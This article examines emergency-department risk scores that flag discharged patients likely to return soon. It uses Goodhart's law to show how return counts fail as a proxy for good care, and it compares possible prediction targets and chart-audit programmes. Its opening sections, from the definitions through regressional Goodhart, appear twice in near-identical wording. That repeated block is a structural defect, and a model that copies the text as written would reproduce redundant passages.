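# Flagging emergency patients who may soon return: what goes wrong when a risk score directs clinical attention

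## What a return-visit flag does, and why a good measure can fail in use

A return-visit score estimates how likely a patient is to come back to a hospital's emergency department (ED) soon after going home from it. The ED sends most patients home, but some return within days because they got worse, were given the wrong diagnosis, or have no family doctor to ask. Nurses have time to telephone only a few of the previous day's patients, and some hospitals use a score to choose which ones. Patients whose scores pass a set threshold are marked with a flag, and staff give them extra attention.

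The hospital wants to provide good, complete care, but returns are easier to count, so it uses them as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for what it cares about. A proxy can track the goal well while people only watch it, but stop doing so once they act on it.

### The terms, and an example department

The index visit is the first ED visit, after which the patient goes home. An early return is an unplanned ED visit soon afterwards, which most researchers define as within 72 hours. "Unplanned" excludes visits that staff asked the patient to make. *Predictors of Admission in Adult Unscheduled Return Visits to the Emergency Department* (Hayward, Hagtvedt and colleagues, 2018), for example, excluded patients who were due to have a cast removed or a scratched cornea rechecked. A return admission is an early return that ends with the hospital admitting the patient. Return admissions are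 rarer than other early returns and usually more serious. In the paper's data from ten EDs around Edmonton, Canada, about a tenth of the returning patients who went home again had made their index visit for a wound check or a prescription, compared with 1.5% of those who were admitted.

A readmission, unlike a return visit to the ED, is a new hospital stay soon after discharge from an earlier one, usually within 30 days. A readmitted patient has already been an inpatient, whereas a returning ED patient may have spent only four hours in the hospital the first time. The terms are used loosely, however. *Deep Learning for Emergency Department Sustainability* (Juang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives "readmissions" as another name for unscheduled return visits, and a reader who takes that literally could easily apply a finding about 30-day readmissions to patients who were never admitted.

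The rate of early returns varies a good deal with where and how they are counted. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of and Predictors for Early Return Visits to the Emergency Department*, used insurance claims for a random million people in Taiwan and found an early return after 4.3% of 158,132 index visits; 24.1% of those returns ended in hospital admission. In Edmonton, Hayward and colleagues found a return after 8.7% of adult visits, but only 8.2% of those returns ended in admission. Multiplying the two percentages for each place gives much closer figures, with return admissions after roughly 1.0% of index visits in Taiwan and 0.7% in Edmonton. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiring to clinical significance*, report 571 return admissions among 73,453 patients at one urban ED in the United States, or 0.78%.

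At that last rate, a hypothetical department that sends 50,000 patients home a year would have 390 return admissions, or about one among the 137 patients it sends home each day. A flag for return admissions is meant to identify that patient before they leave.

### One patient, from index visit to return

Suppose a woman of 71 comes to the emergency department on a Monday evening with abdominal pain. A doctor examines her, the blood tests show little, the pain eases, and the doctor is ready to let her go. Software then reads her record (her age, vital signs, triage urgency, what the staff ordered, and when she last came) and produces a score for her risk of returning. *Assessing Revisit Risk in Emergency Department Patients* (Juang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a workflow for a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. A request for discharge starts the calculation. If the predicted risk is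 low, the discharge goes ahead, and if it is high, the doctor may advise the patient to stay. The paper concedes that its model may not be accurate enough for clinical use. *Development and internal validation of a simple risk stratification score* (2026) presents a simpler, five-item score for returns within 24 hours and warns against relying on it alone.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) lists several ways a flag can reach staff: pop-up alerts that a clinician must dismiss, figures on a dashboard, ranked worklists, links that open a set of recommended orders, and messages to a particular team. Staff notice pop-ups but tire of them. Dashboards don't interrupt anyone and are easy to overlook.

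*Development of an Emergency Department Case Management Case-Finding Tool* (Gallagher, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a score that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used to build a worklist for case managers, the staff who arrange follow-up, home help and support programmes. High-risk patients appear in red at the top of the list. Over three months in 2022, the tool put 692 of 13,566 discharged patients in that group, and 39.5% of the 692 came back to the ED or went into hospital within 30 days. In the two months before, case managers picked 897 patients by hand, and 19.8% of them did so. So the tool was about twice as good at finding people who return. The comparison does not show whether the case managers' help did those people any good. If the help had kept more of the red group safely at home, the tool would have looked worse in this comparison.

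The flag for the woman with abdominal pain might lead a senior doctor to examine her again before she goes, a nurse to phone her on Tuesday, or a clerk to find her a clinic appointment on Wednesday. Or the doctor might admit her that night. These responses require very different resources, from a few minutes for a call to a bed for an admission. Zhang and colleagues doubt that admission is the best response for many patients at risk, who might do better with well-organised care after leaving.

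If she does go home, the 72 hours end on Thursday evening. By then she may have come back with an inflamed gallbladder and been admitted to a ward, which counts as a return admission, or come back for a stronger painkiller and left again, which counts only as an early return. Otherwise, she may be at home and well, at home with a fever and unwilling to face the waiting room again, or she may have gone to another hospital. A department that counts only its own returns cannot distinguish these last three outcomes and records them all as successes. The last is common, at least where patients can choose their hospital freely. Ko and colleagues found that 38.9% of early returns in Taiwan were to a different hospital.

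### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England around 1970. The Bank's research at the time seemed to show a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relation would let it control money through interest rates alone. The Bank lifted the limits in 1971. Banks, now free to compete, bid hard for deposits, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money (the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the relation predicted. The relation for narrow money, which was not the Bank's main gauge, held up. Goodhart noticed that other countries had much the same experience, and that the measure that broke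 down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen to watch.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart turned this into a joke in a footnote, saying that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse. Most people know a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities in *'Improving ratings'*. Goodhart's original covers any attempt to steer by a correlation, including cases like the Bank's, where nobody had set out to falsify a statistic. The shorter version loses some of that breadth because it suggests targets and people straining to meet them.

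*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Return counts can contain differences that large, because a patient who dies at home is counted as one who did not return.

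### Four ways for the proxy to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) breaks the law into four mechanisms, which often occur together. In its basic set-up, someone cares about a goal G, can see only a metric M, and selects the cases in which M is at least some threshold c. A return-visit flag fits this set-up closely, where M is the score and G might be the patient's need for more care.

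Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variant. If the metric M equals the goal G plus noise, selecting for high M selects for both high G and high noise, so the top cases have less of the goal than their metric suggests. If need and noise are both bell-shaped and vary equally, patients who score ten points above average are on average only five points above average in need. Two patients might share a high score, one with an infection that the doctor missed and the other with a cancer that would have brought them back however good the care. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount high values in advance. I think both claims are right, but about different things.

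## What a return-visit flag does, and why a good measure can fail in use

A return-visit score estimates how likely a patient is to come back to a hospital's emergency department (ED) soon after going home from it. The ED sends most patients home, but some return within days because they get worse, were given the wrong diagnosis, or have no family doctor to ask. A nurse with a free hour can phone only a few of the previous day's patients, so some hospitals use a score to choose which ones. Staff see a flag next to each patient whose score passes a set threshold, and those patients get extra attention.

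The hospital wants to provide good and complete care, but it can easily count only return visits. Return visits therefore serve as a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the actual goal. A proxy can track its goal well while people only watch it, then stop doing so once they act on it.

### The terms, and an example department

The index visit is the first ED visit, after which the patient goes home. An early return is an unplanned ED visit soon afterwards; most researchers use a limit of 72 hours. "Unplanned" excludes people whom staff asked to come back. For example, Hayward, Hagtvedt and colleagues (2018), in *Predictors of Admission in Adult Unscheduled Return Visits to the Emergency Department*, excluded patients who were due to have a cast removed or a scratched cornea rechecked. A return admission is an early return in which the hospital admits the patient. Return admissions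 are rarer than other early returns and usually more serious. In Hayward and colleagues' data from ten EDs around Edmonton, Canada, about a tenth of the returning patients who went home again had first come for a wound check or a prescription, compared with 1.5% of those who were admitted.

A readmission, unlike a return visit, is a new hospital stay that begins soon after discharge from an earlier stay, usually within 30 days. A readmitted patient has already been an inpatient, whereas an ED patient may have spent only four hours in the hospital. But usage is loose. *Deep Learning for Emergency Department Sustainability* (Juang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives "readmissions" as another name for unscheduled return visits. A reader who takes that literally could easily apply a finding about 30-day readmissions to people who were never inpatients.

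The rate of early returns depends a good deal on where and how one counts them. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of and Predictors for Early Return Visits to the Emergency Department*, used insurance claims for a random million people in Taiwan and found an early return after 4.3% of 158,132 index visits; 24.1% of those returns ended in hospital admission. In Edmonton, Hayward and colleagues found returns after 8.7% of adult visits, about twice the Taiwanese rate, but only 8.2% of those returns ended in admission. Multiplying the two figures for each place gives much closer rates of return admission, at roughly 1.0% of index visits in Taiwan and 0.7% in Edmonton. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiring to clinical significance*, report 571 return admissions among 73,453 patients at one urban ED in the United States, or 0.78%.

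At that last rate, a hypothetical department that sends 50,000 patients home a year would have 390 return admissions, or about one among the 137 patients sent home each day. A flag for return admissions is meant to identify that patient before they leave.

### One patient, from index visit to return

Suppose a 71-year-old woman comes in with abdominal pain. A doctor examines her, the blood tests show little, the pain eases, and the doctor is ready to discharge her. Software then calculates her risk of returning from her record, including her age, her vital signs, her triage urgency, what the staff ordered, and when she last came. *Assessing Revisit Risk in Emergency Department Patients* (Juang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of workflow for a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. A discharge request triggers the calculation. If the predicted risk is low, the discharge goes ahead, and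 if it is high, the doctor may advise the patient to stay. The paper concedes that its model may not be accurate enough for clinical use. *Development and internal validation of a simple risk stratification score* (2026) presents a simpler, five-item score for returns within 24 hours and warns against relying on it alone.

The flag can reach staff in several ways. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) lists pop-up alerts that a clinician must dismiss, figures on a dashboard, ranked worklists, links that open a set of recommended orders, and messages to a particular team. Staff notice pop-ups but get worn out by them, while dashboards don't interrupt anyone and are easy to overlook.

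Duke University Hospital in North Carolina chose to show its risk score in a worklist for case managers, the staff who arrange follow-up, home help and support programmes. *Development of an Emergency Department Case Management Case-Finding Tool* (Gallagher, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which lists high-risk patients in red at the top. Over three months in 2022, it put 692 of 13,566 discharged patients in that group, and 39.5% of them came back to the ED or went into hospital within 30 days. In the previous two months, when case managers found patients by hand, 19.8% of the 897 they found did so. The tool was therefore about twice as good at finding people who return. The comparison doesn't show whether the case managers' help benefited those patients. If the help had kept more of the high-risk group safely at home, fewer of them would have returned and the tool would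 have looked worse.

The woman's flag might lead a senior doctor to examine her again before she leaves, a nurse to telephone her on Tuesday, or a clerk to find her a clinic appointment on Wednesday. The doctor might also admit her that night, which would take up a bed, whereas a call takes only minutes. Zhang and colleagues doubt that admission is the best answer for many patients at risk, who might do better with well-organised care after leaving.

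If she does go home, the 72 hours end on Thursday evening. By then she may have come back with an inflamed gallbladder and been admitted, which counts as a return admission. She may have come back for a stronger painkiller and left again, which counts only as an early return. Otherwise, she may be at home and well, be at home with a fever and unwilling to face the waiting room again, or have gone to another hospital. A department that tracks only its own returns cannot tell these last three outcomes apart, and counts them all as successes. Going to another hospital is common, at least where patients can choose their hospital freely. Ko and colleagues found that 38.9% of early returns in Taiwan were to a different hospital.

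### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England around 1970. At the time, the Bank's research seemed to show a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, because a stable relation would mean that interest rates alone could keep money under control. After the limits were lifted in 1971, banks competed hard for deposits, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money (the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the relation predicted. The relation for narrow money, which was not the Bank's main gauge, held up. Other countries had much the same experience, and the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one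 the central bank had chosen to watch.

At a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975, Goodhart turned this into a joke in a footnote, saying that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities in *‘Improving ratings’*. This version is catchier, but it suggests people straining to meet targets. The original covers any attempt to use a correlation for control, including the Bank's, in which nobody had set out to falsify a statistic.

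El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often the two differ by a very large amount. Return counts can contain discrepancies that large, because the department counts a patient who dies at home as one who did not return.

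### Four ways for the proxy to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) breaks the law into four mechanisms, which often occur together. In its basic set-up, which fits a flag closely, someone cares about a goal G, can see only a metric M, and selects the cases in which M is at least some threshold c. For the flag, M is the score and G might be the patient's need for more care.

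Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variant. If M = G + noise, selecting for high M selects for both high G and high noise, so the cases at the top have less of the goal than their metric suggests. If need and noise are both bell-shaped and vary equally, patients who score ten points above average are on average only five points above average in need. Two patients might share the same high score, one with an infection that the doctor missed and one with a cancer that would have brought them back however good the care. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount high values in advance. Discounting corrects a department's expectations of its list, but shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged, so the same patients remain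 at the top.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches extreme values of a measure, where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. A score that counts earlier visits will put a man who has come thirty times this year at the top of the list. A rise from one visit to three may well mean that an illness is not settling, but thirty visits probably mean something else. Hayward and colleagues found that returners with few visits in the year had about twice the odds of admission, and they suggest that frequent attenders come for reasons such as social instability or the lack of a family doctor. A second look by a senior doctor does little about either. Hayward and colleagues left the heaviest users out of their main analysis, as did Ko and colleagues, and a score built on data with those patients removed would have no basis for ranking them.

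Causal Goodhart comes from the intervention itself. Suppose the doctor, worried by the flag, admits the woman with abdominal pain on Monday night. She cannot have an early return because she never went home. The count of early returns falls by the same amount whether or not she needed the bed, but her care improves only if she needed it. When doctors admit patients because of the flag, we can therefore learn nothing about the care of these patients from the absence of a return.

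Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant give the stock example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, perhaps legendary, that led people to breed cobras. In an ED, a manager answerable for the return rate could have staff mark doubtful cases as expected to return. Edmonton's record system has such a mark, and Hayward and colleagues properly excluded the 3,354 patients who had it. If staff used the mark dishonestly, it would lower the return rate without changing anything for patients.

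### Sharing out attention, and answering for a number

Hospitals can use a score to divide attention among patients, or they can hold staff or whole departments accountable for meeting a target return rate. It helps to distinguish the two because they fail in different ways. Return rates already serve as performance measures. Hayward and colleagues describe the 72-hour return as a common indicator in emergency medicine, and Ko and colleagues apply it to individual physicians, although *Factors associated with overall and high-risk return visits to the emergency department* (2025) reports that only 5 to 10% of returns are directly tied to earlier care. Once people are held accountable for the rate, they have a reason to change it by any available means, and a hospital can respond by auditing the records or lowering the stakes.

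Using a risk score to direct attention can go wrong even when no one games the measure. Suppose the example department switches on its flag, nobody's pay or reputation depends on the result, and return admissions fall from 390 to 300 the next year. That drop of 90 may include three groups that the count does not separate: patients whom a senior doctor re-examined and treated properly, patients whom a cautious doctor admitted at the index visit whether or not they needed it, and patients who later went to another hospital.

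The measure can also make good care look like a failure. Suppose a nurse telephones the woman on Tuesday because of the flag, hears that she has a fever, and tells her to come straight in. That call may be the most useful result of the flag that week, but the woman's visit may well be recorded as an early return.

Staff also need more than a correct prediction to decide what to do. Zhang and colleagues point out that a patient who will not follow the care plan needs a very different response from one whose critical illness the doctor missed. They think that labeling patients only as high or low risk is unlikely to give staff enough information to act on. A busy team may give both patients the same phone call. Changing incentives would not prevent that mistake, because incentives did not cause it.

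Some hospitals may score patients for their risk of returning while also judging staff by the return rate. Those staff then have a list, before patients leave, of the ones most likely to raise that rate.

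## Choosing what to predict: what an early return shows about care

Before a department can score patients, it has to decide which event the score will predict. The early return is the obvious candidate because many hospitals already count it as a measure of quality, on the assumption that a patient who comes back soon did not get what they needed the first time. Ko and colleagues cite an early study by Lerman and Kobernick, who found 255 returns within 72 hours among 64,336 visits and judged 83 of them avoidable with better care or better explanation. Concern about early returns was partly legal, because many of the patients who sued a hospital had come to its ED more than once with the same complaint.

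Readmissions later became an official quality measure in the United States, with financial penalties, and the same reasoning seemed to apply to the ED. *In-Hospital Outcomes and Costs Among Patients Hospitalized During a Return Visit* (Sabbatini, Kocher and colleagues, 2016) tested that reasoning.

### How returning patients fare in hospital

If return admissions come from unsafe discharges, these patients should reach the ward later in their illness and do worse than people admitted straight away. Sabbatini and colleagues tested this in the 2013 records of 424 hospitals in Florida and New York, which covered about 9 million index visits. They compared 86,012 patients who went home and then entered hospital through an ED within seven days with 1.6 million patients whom doctors admitted at the index visit and who did not come back.

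The returning patients did better than those admitted directly. After adjustment for age, sex, race, other illnesses and insurance, 1.85% of them died in hospital, compared with 2.48% of direct admissions, and 23.3% needed intensive care, compared with 29.0%. Their stays cost about $630 less, though they were slightly longer (5.16 days compared with 4.97). Readmitted patients did worse than the direct admissions, and 3.43% of them died, so findings about readmissions are a poor guide to returns after an ED visit.

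In *Inpatient Outcomes Following a Return Visit to the Emergency Department*, Tsai, Ling and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a random third of Taiwan's ED visits from 2012 and 2013, using a 72-hour window. They compared 37,118 return admissions with 477,326 direct ones. Intensive care was again less common after a return (adjusted odds ratio 0.78), but mortality was no longer lower (odds ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.12).

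These results count against the idea that return admissions are mostly disasters, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the first discharge was right. Doctors admit the patients who look sickest, so the people they send home should do better in hospital if they are admitted later, even if the delay hurt some of them. The returning American patients were nine years younger on average than those admitted at the first visit and had fewer other illnesses. Statistical adjustment can account for age and recorded diagnoses, but not for how ill someone looked at the first visit. To judge the discharge, we would need to know how the same patients would have fared if they had been admitted then.

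*In-Hospital Outcomes in Patients Admitted to the Intensive Care Unit* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares patients who were somewhat more alike, because all of them were ill enough for intensive care. At two large Taiwanese hospitals, 21.0% of the 641 patients who reached intensive care after a return within 14 days died, compared with 19.3% of the 11,434 who went there from the index visit. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.08, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.32, which is compatible with no difference or with odds of death almost a third higher for those who had returned.

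Both of the large studies also miss patients who died before they could return. Tsai and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.12% of patients die after an ED discharge, and conclude that this is too few to have changed their results much. That conclusion seems hasty, because 0.12% of the 2.5 million patients sent home in their data is about 3,000 people, twice the 1,447 deaths they counted among return admissions. In the American data, roughly 1,000 unseen deaths, or 0.014% of the patients sent home, would close the unadjusted gap in mortality. Sabbatini and colleagues put the true rate of such deaths at under 0.05%, a limit more than three times as high. Some of these patients went home expecting to die, so not all of the deaths should be counted as failures.

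### What reviewers find in the charts

Reading the notes is a more direct way to judge the first visit. For *Emergency Department Return Visits Resulting in Admission* (2016), three physicians independently reviewed all of the related return admissions that followed 45,071 ED discharges, about 430 cases (0.96%). They judged the original management acceptable in 92.6% of cases and suboptimal in 7.4%. They attributed 94.9% of the admissions to the illness, 1.6% to the patient and 3.5% to the physician. So in at least half of the cases with suboptimal care, the reviewers did not attribute the return to the physician. The paper lists pediatrics among its keywords, and results from children may not apply to a department that mostly treats adults.

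Lin and colleagues also report a 2015 estimate, by Jiménez-Puente and colleagues, that return visits identify quality problems with a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 68%. Sensitivity is the share of problems that a test detects, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it correctly classifies as problem-free. These figures must describe sorting among patients who returned, because more than 90% of all discharged patients don't return, which would put specificity over all discharges above 90%. Suppose a department has 1,000 returns and 100 of them involve a quality problem. A test this accurate would flag 66 of the 100, along with 288 returns without a problem, so fewer than one in five flagged returns would involve a quality problem.

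### Why patients come back

Researchers who sort returns by cause disagree widely about the proportions. *Unscheduled return visits to a Dutch inner-city emergency department* attributes 49% of 2,492 related returns to the illness and 41% to the patient. In a hospital in Riyadh, Alalshaikh, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Reasons and Hospital Admission Rates of 72‐Hour Emergency Department Revisits*, attributed 96.5% of 573 returns to disease progression and one to a physician. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Alalshaikh and colleagues counted a return as disease progression if the condition had got worse or the symptoms had failed to improve, so a missed appendicitis would count. Sabbatini and colleagues describe research that instead counted progression as an error if the doctor should have foreseen it, and reviewers who know the outcome tend to judge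 it foreseeable.

A small share of returns result from errors, such as a missed diagnosis, the wrong treatment, or a discharge with no follow-up for someone who could not manage alone. In many others, the illness gets worse despite reasonable care. The return admissions in Florida and New York included many skin infections, kidney stones and stomach upsets, for which doctors commonly try home treatment first. Home treatment fails for some patients, but admitting everyone at first would fill beds with people who would have recovered at home.

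Other patients return because they have nowhere else to go. EMOttawa Blog's *ED Return Visits Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) describes interviews by Rising and colleagues with 60 adults who had come back within nine days. Few thought the first visit had been careless. They talked about fear, symptoms that nobody had explained, and difficulty getting a timely appointment, and many believed the ED was the fastest or only place to get an answer.

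Early returns can also reflect patient choice. Sabbatini and colleagues cite a trial with 101 chest-pain patients who would otherwise have gone to an observation unit. After a simple explanation of the options and risks, up to 42% would have chosen to go home. Patients who make that choice accept some chance of having to come back.

Finally, some patients return because staff advised them to. The doctor who discharges the 71-year-old woman with abdominal pain tells her to come straight back if she develops a fever. She develops one on Wednesday and returns, and surgeons remove an inflamed gallbladder. Studies seldom record this kind of conditional advice, so her return counts as unplanned and looks the same in the data as a return after a careless discharge.

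Preventing that return could easily harm her. If staff give vaguer advice, or a nurse reassures her by telephone when she should come in, she reaches the surgeon later and sicker. The doctor could instead admit her on Monday, but a hospital stay has its own risks. EMOttawa Blog cites research by Bates and colleagues in which 23.6% of inpatients suffered at least one adverse event, meaning harm from their care, and 1.0% suffered one that was preventable and serious or worse. Some rate of returns is a sign of sensible discharging, but Sabbatini and colleagues say that nobody knows the best rate.

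### Returns and deaths missing from the data

A prediction model learns from labels, the recorded outcomes of past patients. Even if a department accepts early returns as its target, many of its patients will have the wrong label.

*Revisit rates and associated costs after an emergency department encounter* (Duseja, Bardach and colleagues, 2015) followed adults in six American states from 2006 to 2010 and found that 8.2% came back within three days, 32% of them to a different hospital. Counting only returns to the same hospital would have given a rate of about 5.6%. Earlier estimates had ranged from 2.7% to 3.4%, according to MDedge.

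A score trained on one hospital's records therefore estimates the chance that a patient will come back to that hospital. Someone who lives next to a different hospital gets a low score for reasons unrelated to health. This problem may be worst for small hospitals. Tsai and colleagues found that patients admitted on a return visit were more likely than those admitted directly to be in a regional hospital or academic centre, perhaps because they had chosen a larger hospital the second time. A community hospital without access to those records would miss many of its most serious returns, and a score trained on its data would rate such patients as safe to send home. Linked regional records or insurance claims can fix most of this problem, though obtaining them takes time and requires permissions.

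Deaths at home are also recorded as "no return". They have little effect on the data when the target is any return, because the overall return rate is 8%, but they matter more when the target is return admission. Return admissions follow 0.78% of discharges and deaths at home up to 0.12%, so there could be one mislabelled death for every six or seven correctly labelled return admissions. People who don't reach care then look healthier in the data than they are, as they do in scores that use health cost as a proxy for need.

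Other labels err in the opposite direction by counting patients who come back for something new. In *Unscheduled return visits to the emergency department with ICU admission* (2019), Aaronson and colleagues searched about eleven years of records at one large American ED, covering 1.1 million visits, for patients who went home and then needed intensive care within 14 days. They found 511, and senior doctors judged only 223 of those returns to be related to the index visit. Matching diagnoses by computer is a poor substitute for that judgement, because a patient first seen for chest pain who returns with a clot in the lung very probably has the same illness under a different diagnosis code.

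### Comparing the possible targets

The table compares five candidates. The yearly numbers come from applying published rates to the example department, which sends 50,000 patients home a year. The rates come from different hospitals and cover different time windows, so only the rough sizes matter.

| Target | Closeness to harm | Cases a year | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any early return | Loose: most follow from illness, access or choice | About 4,100, at the rate Duseja and colleagues found | Easy: staff can discourage returns or mark them as expected |
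| Return admission | Closer, but includes sound trials of home care | About 390 | Fairly easy: doctors can admit at the index visit, or avoid admitting at the return |
| Return to intensive care | Close: the patient is gravely ill, though often for a new reason | 23 or more, at the rate Aaronson and colleagues found | Harder, though the supply of beds affects it |
| Death after discharge | Closest, though some deaths are expected | 25 to 60 | Very hard, if the hospital can check a death register |
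| Missed diagnosis | A direct record of failed care, with or without lasting harm | Unknown until someone reads the charts | Depends on how strictly reviewers judge colleagues |

Frequency matters because a model needs many examples to learn from. A department that sees 4,100 returns a year can train a score to predict them from its own data. To predict deaths, of which there are only 25 a year, it would have to wait decades or pool records with other hospitals.

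The choice of target also changes which patients get flagged. *Factors associated with overall and high-risk return visits to the emergency department* compares any return with a high-risk return, defined as one that led to intensive care, emergency surgery or a cardiac arrest. Among 39,138 index visits in Taiwan, there were 3,201 returns, of which only 78 were high-risk. Patients who returned for any reason were about the same age as those who did not return, but the high-risk group was eleven years older than everyone else. Patients whom triage nurses had rated less urgent had higher odds of returning overall, whereas high-risk returners had tended to get more urgent ratings at the index visit. A high fever that settled during the stay was associated with returns overall, while low, fluctuating oxygen levels were associated with high-risk returns. The odds ratio for oxygen was 2.4, but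 with only 78 cases the confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.99). A score trained on all returns could therefore rank a feverish young adult above a breathless 80-year-old on the nurse's list.

However, choosing a rarer target can mean finding fewer problems overall. In Aaronson and colleagues' data, 31 of the 511 returns to intensive care (6.1%) followed a deviation from proper care. Their earlier review of 72-hour returns at the same ED had found 50 deviations in 2,001 cases (2.5%). A chart was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to reveal a problem if the patient had gone to intensive care. But the 50 deviations came from three years of records and the 31 from eleven, or about seventeen a year against three. A department that reviewed only returns to intensive care would read far fewer charts but miss most of the problems it could have found.

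Missed diagnosis seems the best target in principle, since a second look by a senior doctor could correct it. *Risk Factors for Emergency Department Unscheduled Return Visits* uses the Institute of Medicine's definition of diagnostic error, a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem. A computer can't identify such a failure from a record, because someone has to judge what the first doctor could have known at the time. Patients who never come back seldom get that review.

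Published scores for serious returns need careful reading, because some of them predict what will happen to patients who have already come back. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting high-risk return at emergency department presentation*, developed the HANDLE-24 score from 1,224 returns to a Taipei hospital in 2019 and checked it on 985 returns there in 2020. It predicts whether a returning patient will go to intensive care or die in hospital. A patient gets points for high blood pressure, chest discomfort, abnormal blood sodium, breathing that is too fast or too slow, liver disease, a more urgent triage level than last time, and a return within 24 hours. The AUC, the chance that a random patient with the bad outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, was 0.816 in 2019 and 0.804 in 2020.

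Suppose the woman with abdominal pain has high blood pressure (2 points) and comes back on Tuesday afternoon, within 24 hours (2 points), with a more urgent triage level (6 points). Her 10 points put her in the moderate group, in which 27.5% of patients had the bad outcome, compared with 3.0% in the low group. Staff could well see her sooner because of that score. But it could not have helped on Monday night, because eight of the ten points come from her return visit. HANDLE-24 therefore can't flag patients at discharge, and its AUC is no evidence that anyone could predict the same outcomes a day earlier.

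For a flag at discharge, the most defensible target is probably return admission or death within the window, with records from neighbouring hospitals included. These outcomes are common enough together for a model to learn from, and a patient who dies without returning is no longer counted as a success. The target still includes the woman who came back because her doctor told her to, so a department should not expect a good flag to reduce the count to zero.

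### Return admissions as a prompt for review

The best case for counting return admissions is that they help hospitals choose which charts to audit, a use that has little to do with prediction. Ontario has used them this way since 2016. Hospitals in its programme review a sample of patients who came back within 72 hours and were admitted. They also review returns within seven days for three "sentinel" diagnoses that are dangerous to miss: heart attack, sepsis in children, and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

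According to EMOttawa Blog, 86 EDs completed 12,852 audits in the first three years and found an adverse event or quality issue in 23.4% of them. The rate was 21.9% for the general group and 45.1% for the sentinel diagnoses. Ontario Health's *Emergency Department Return Visit Quality Program Report on the 2024/25 Cycle* (2025) gives a rate of 26.3% for 5,257 audits at 159 sites. Most of the problems fell under patient management, delayed or incorrect diagnosis, and unsafe decisions to discharge. Among the sentinel cases, Ontario Health's report on the 2021 results lists problems in 37 of 89 heart attacks, 7 of 20 cases of child sepsis and 12 of 15 haemorrhages.

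These yields are about three times the 7.4% that the three physicians found, but the measures differ slightly because Ontario counts problems with the wider system, such as poor access to scans, as well as the doctor's management. Its hospitals also audit only about a tenth of eligible returns, so the yield may differ among the rest. *Adverse events in patients with return emergency department visits* (Calder, Pozgay and Riff, 2015) reported a rate between the two, with an adverse event in 12% of returns within 72 hours. The share of Ontario's sentinel cases with a problem has since fallen to 36.6%. That may reflect better care, but the hospitals report on themselves, and Ontario Health says its interpretation of the trend assumes they have kept judging cases in the same way.

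A yield of one in five, or even one in eight, is good enough for this purpose. If a reviewer opens a chart and finds that the care was sound, the false alarm does the patient no harm. The return has already happened, so nobody can prevent it by admitting the patient. Ontario's guidance warns hospitals against making the number of returns a target, because that could lead to needless admissions and tests. Sabbatini and colleagues have doubts about the measure but see value in tracking returns for internal review.

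The audits could also improve the score. If reviewers in the example department read all 390 charts a year and found problems at Ontario's rate of 21.9%, they would find about 85 cases a year in which better care at the index visit was possible. After several years, or sooner if neighbouring hospitals pooled their reviews, a department could train a score on those cases and check whether it flags different patients from a score trained on return admissions alone.

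## Checking whether the score is accurate enough to direct attention

A department that has chosen return admissions as its target still needs to check how well a score predicts them. Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a return admission scores higher than one without. The AUC measures only how well the score ranks patients and does not account for how rare return admissions are, so a department cannot use it to work out how many patients it will flag or how many of those flags will be right.

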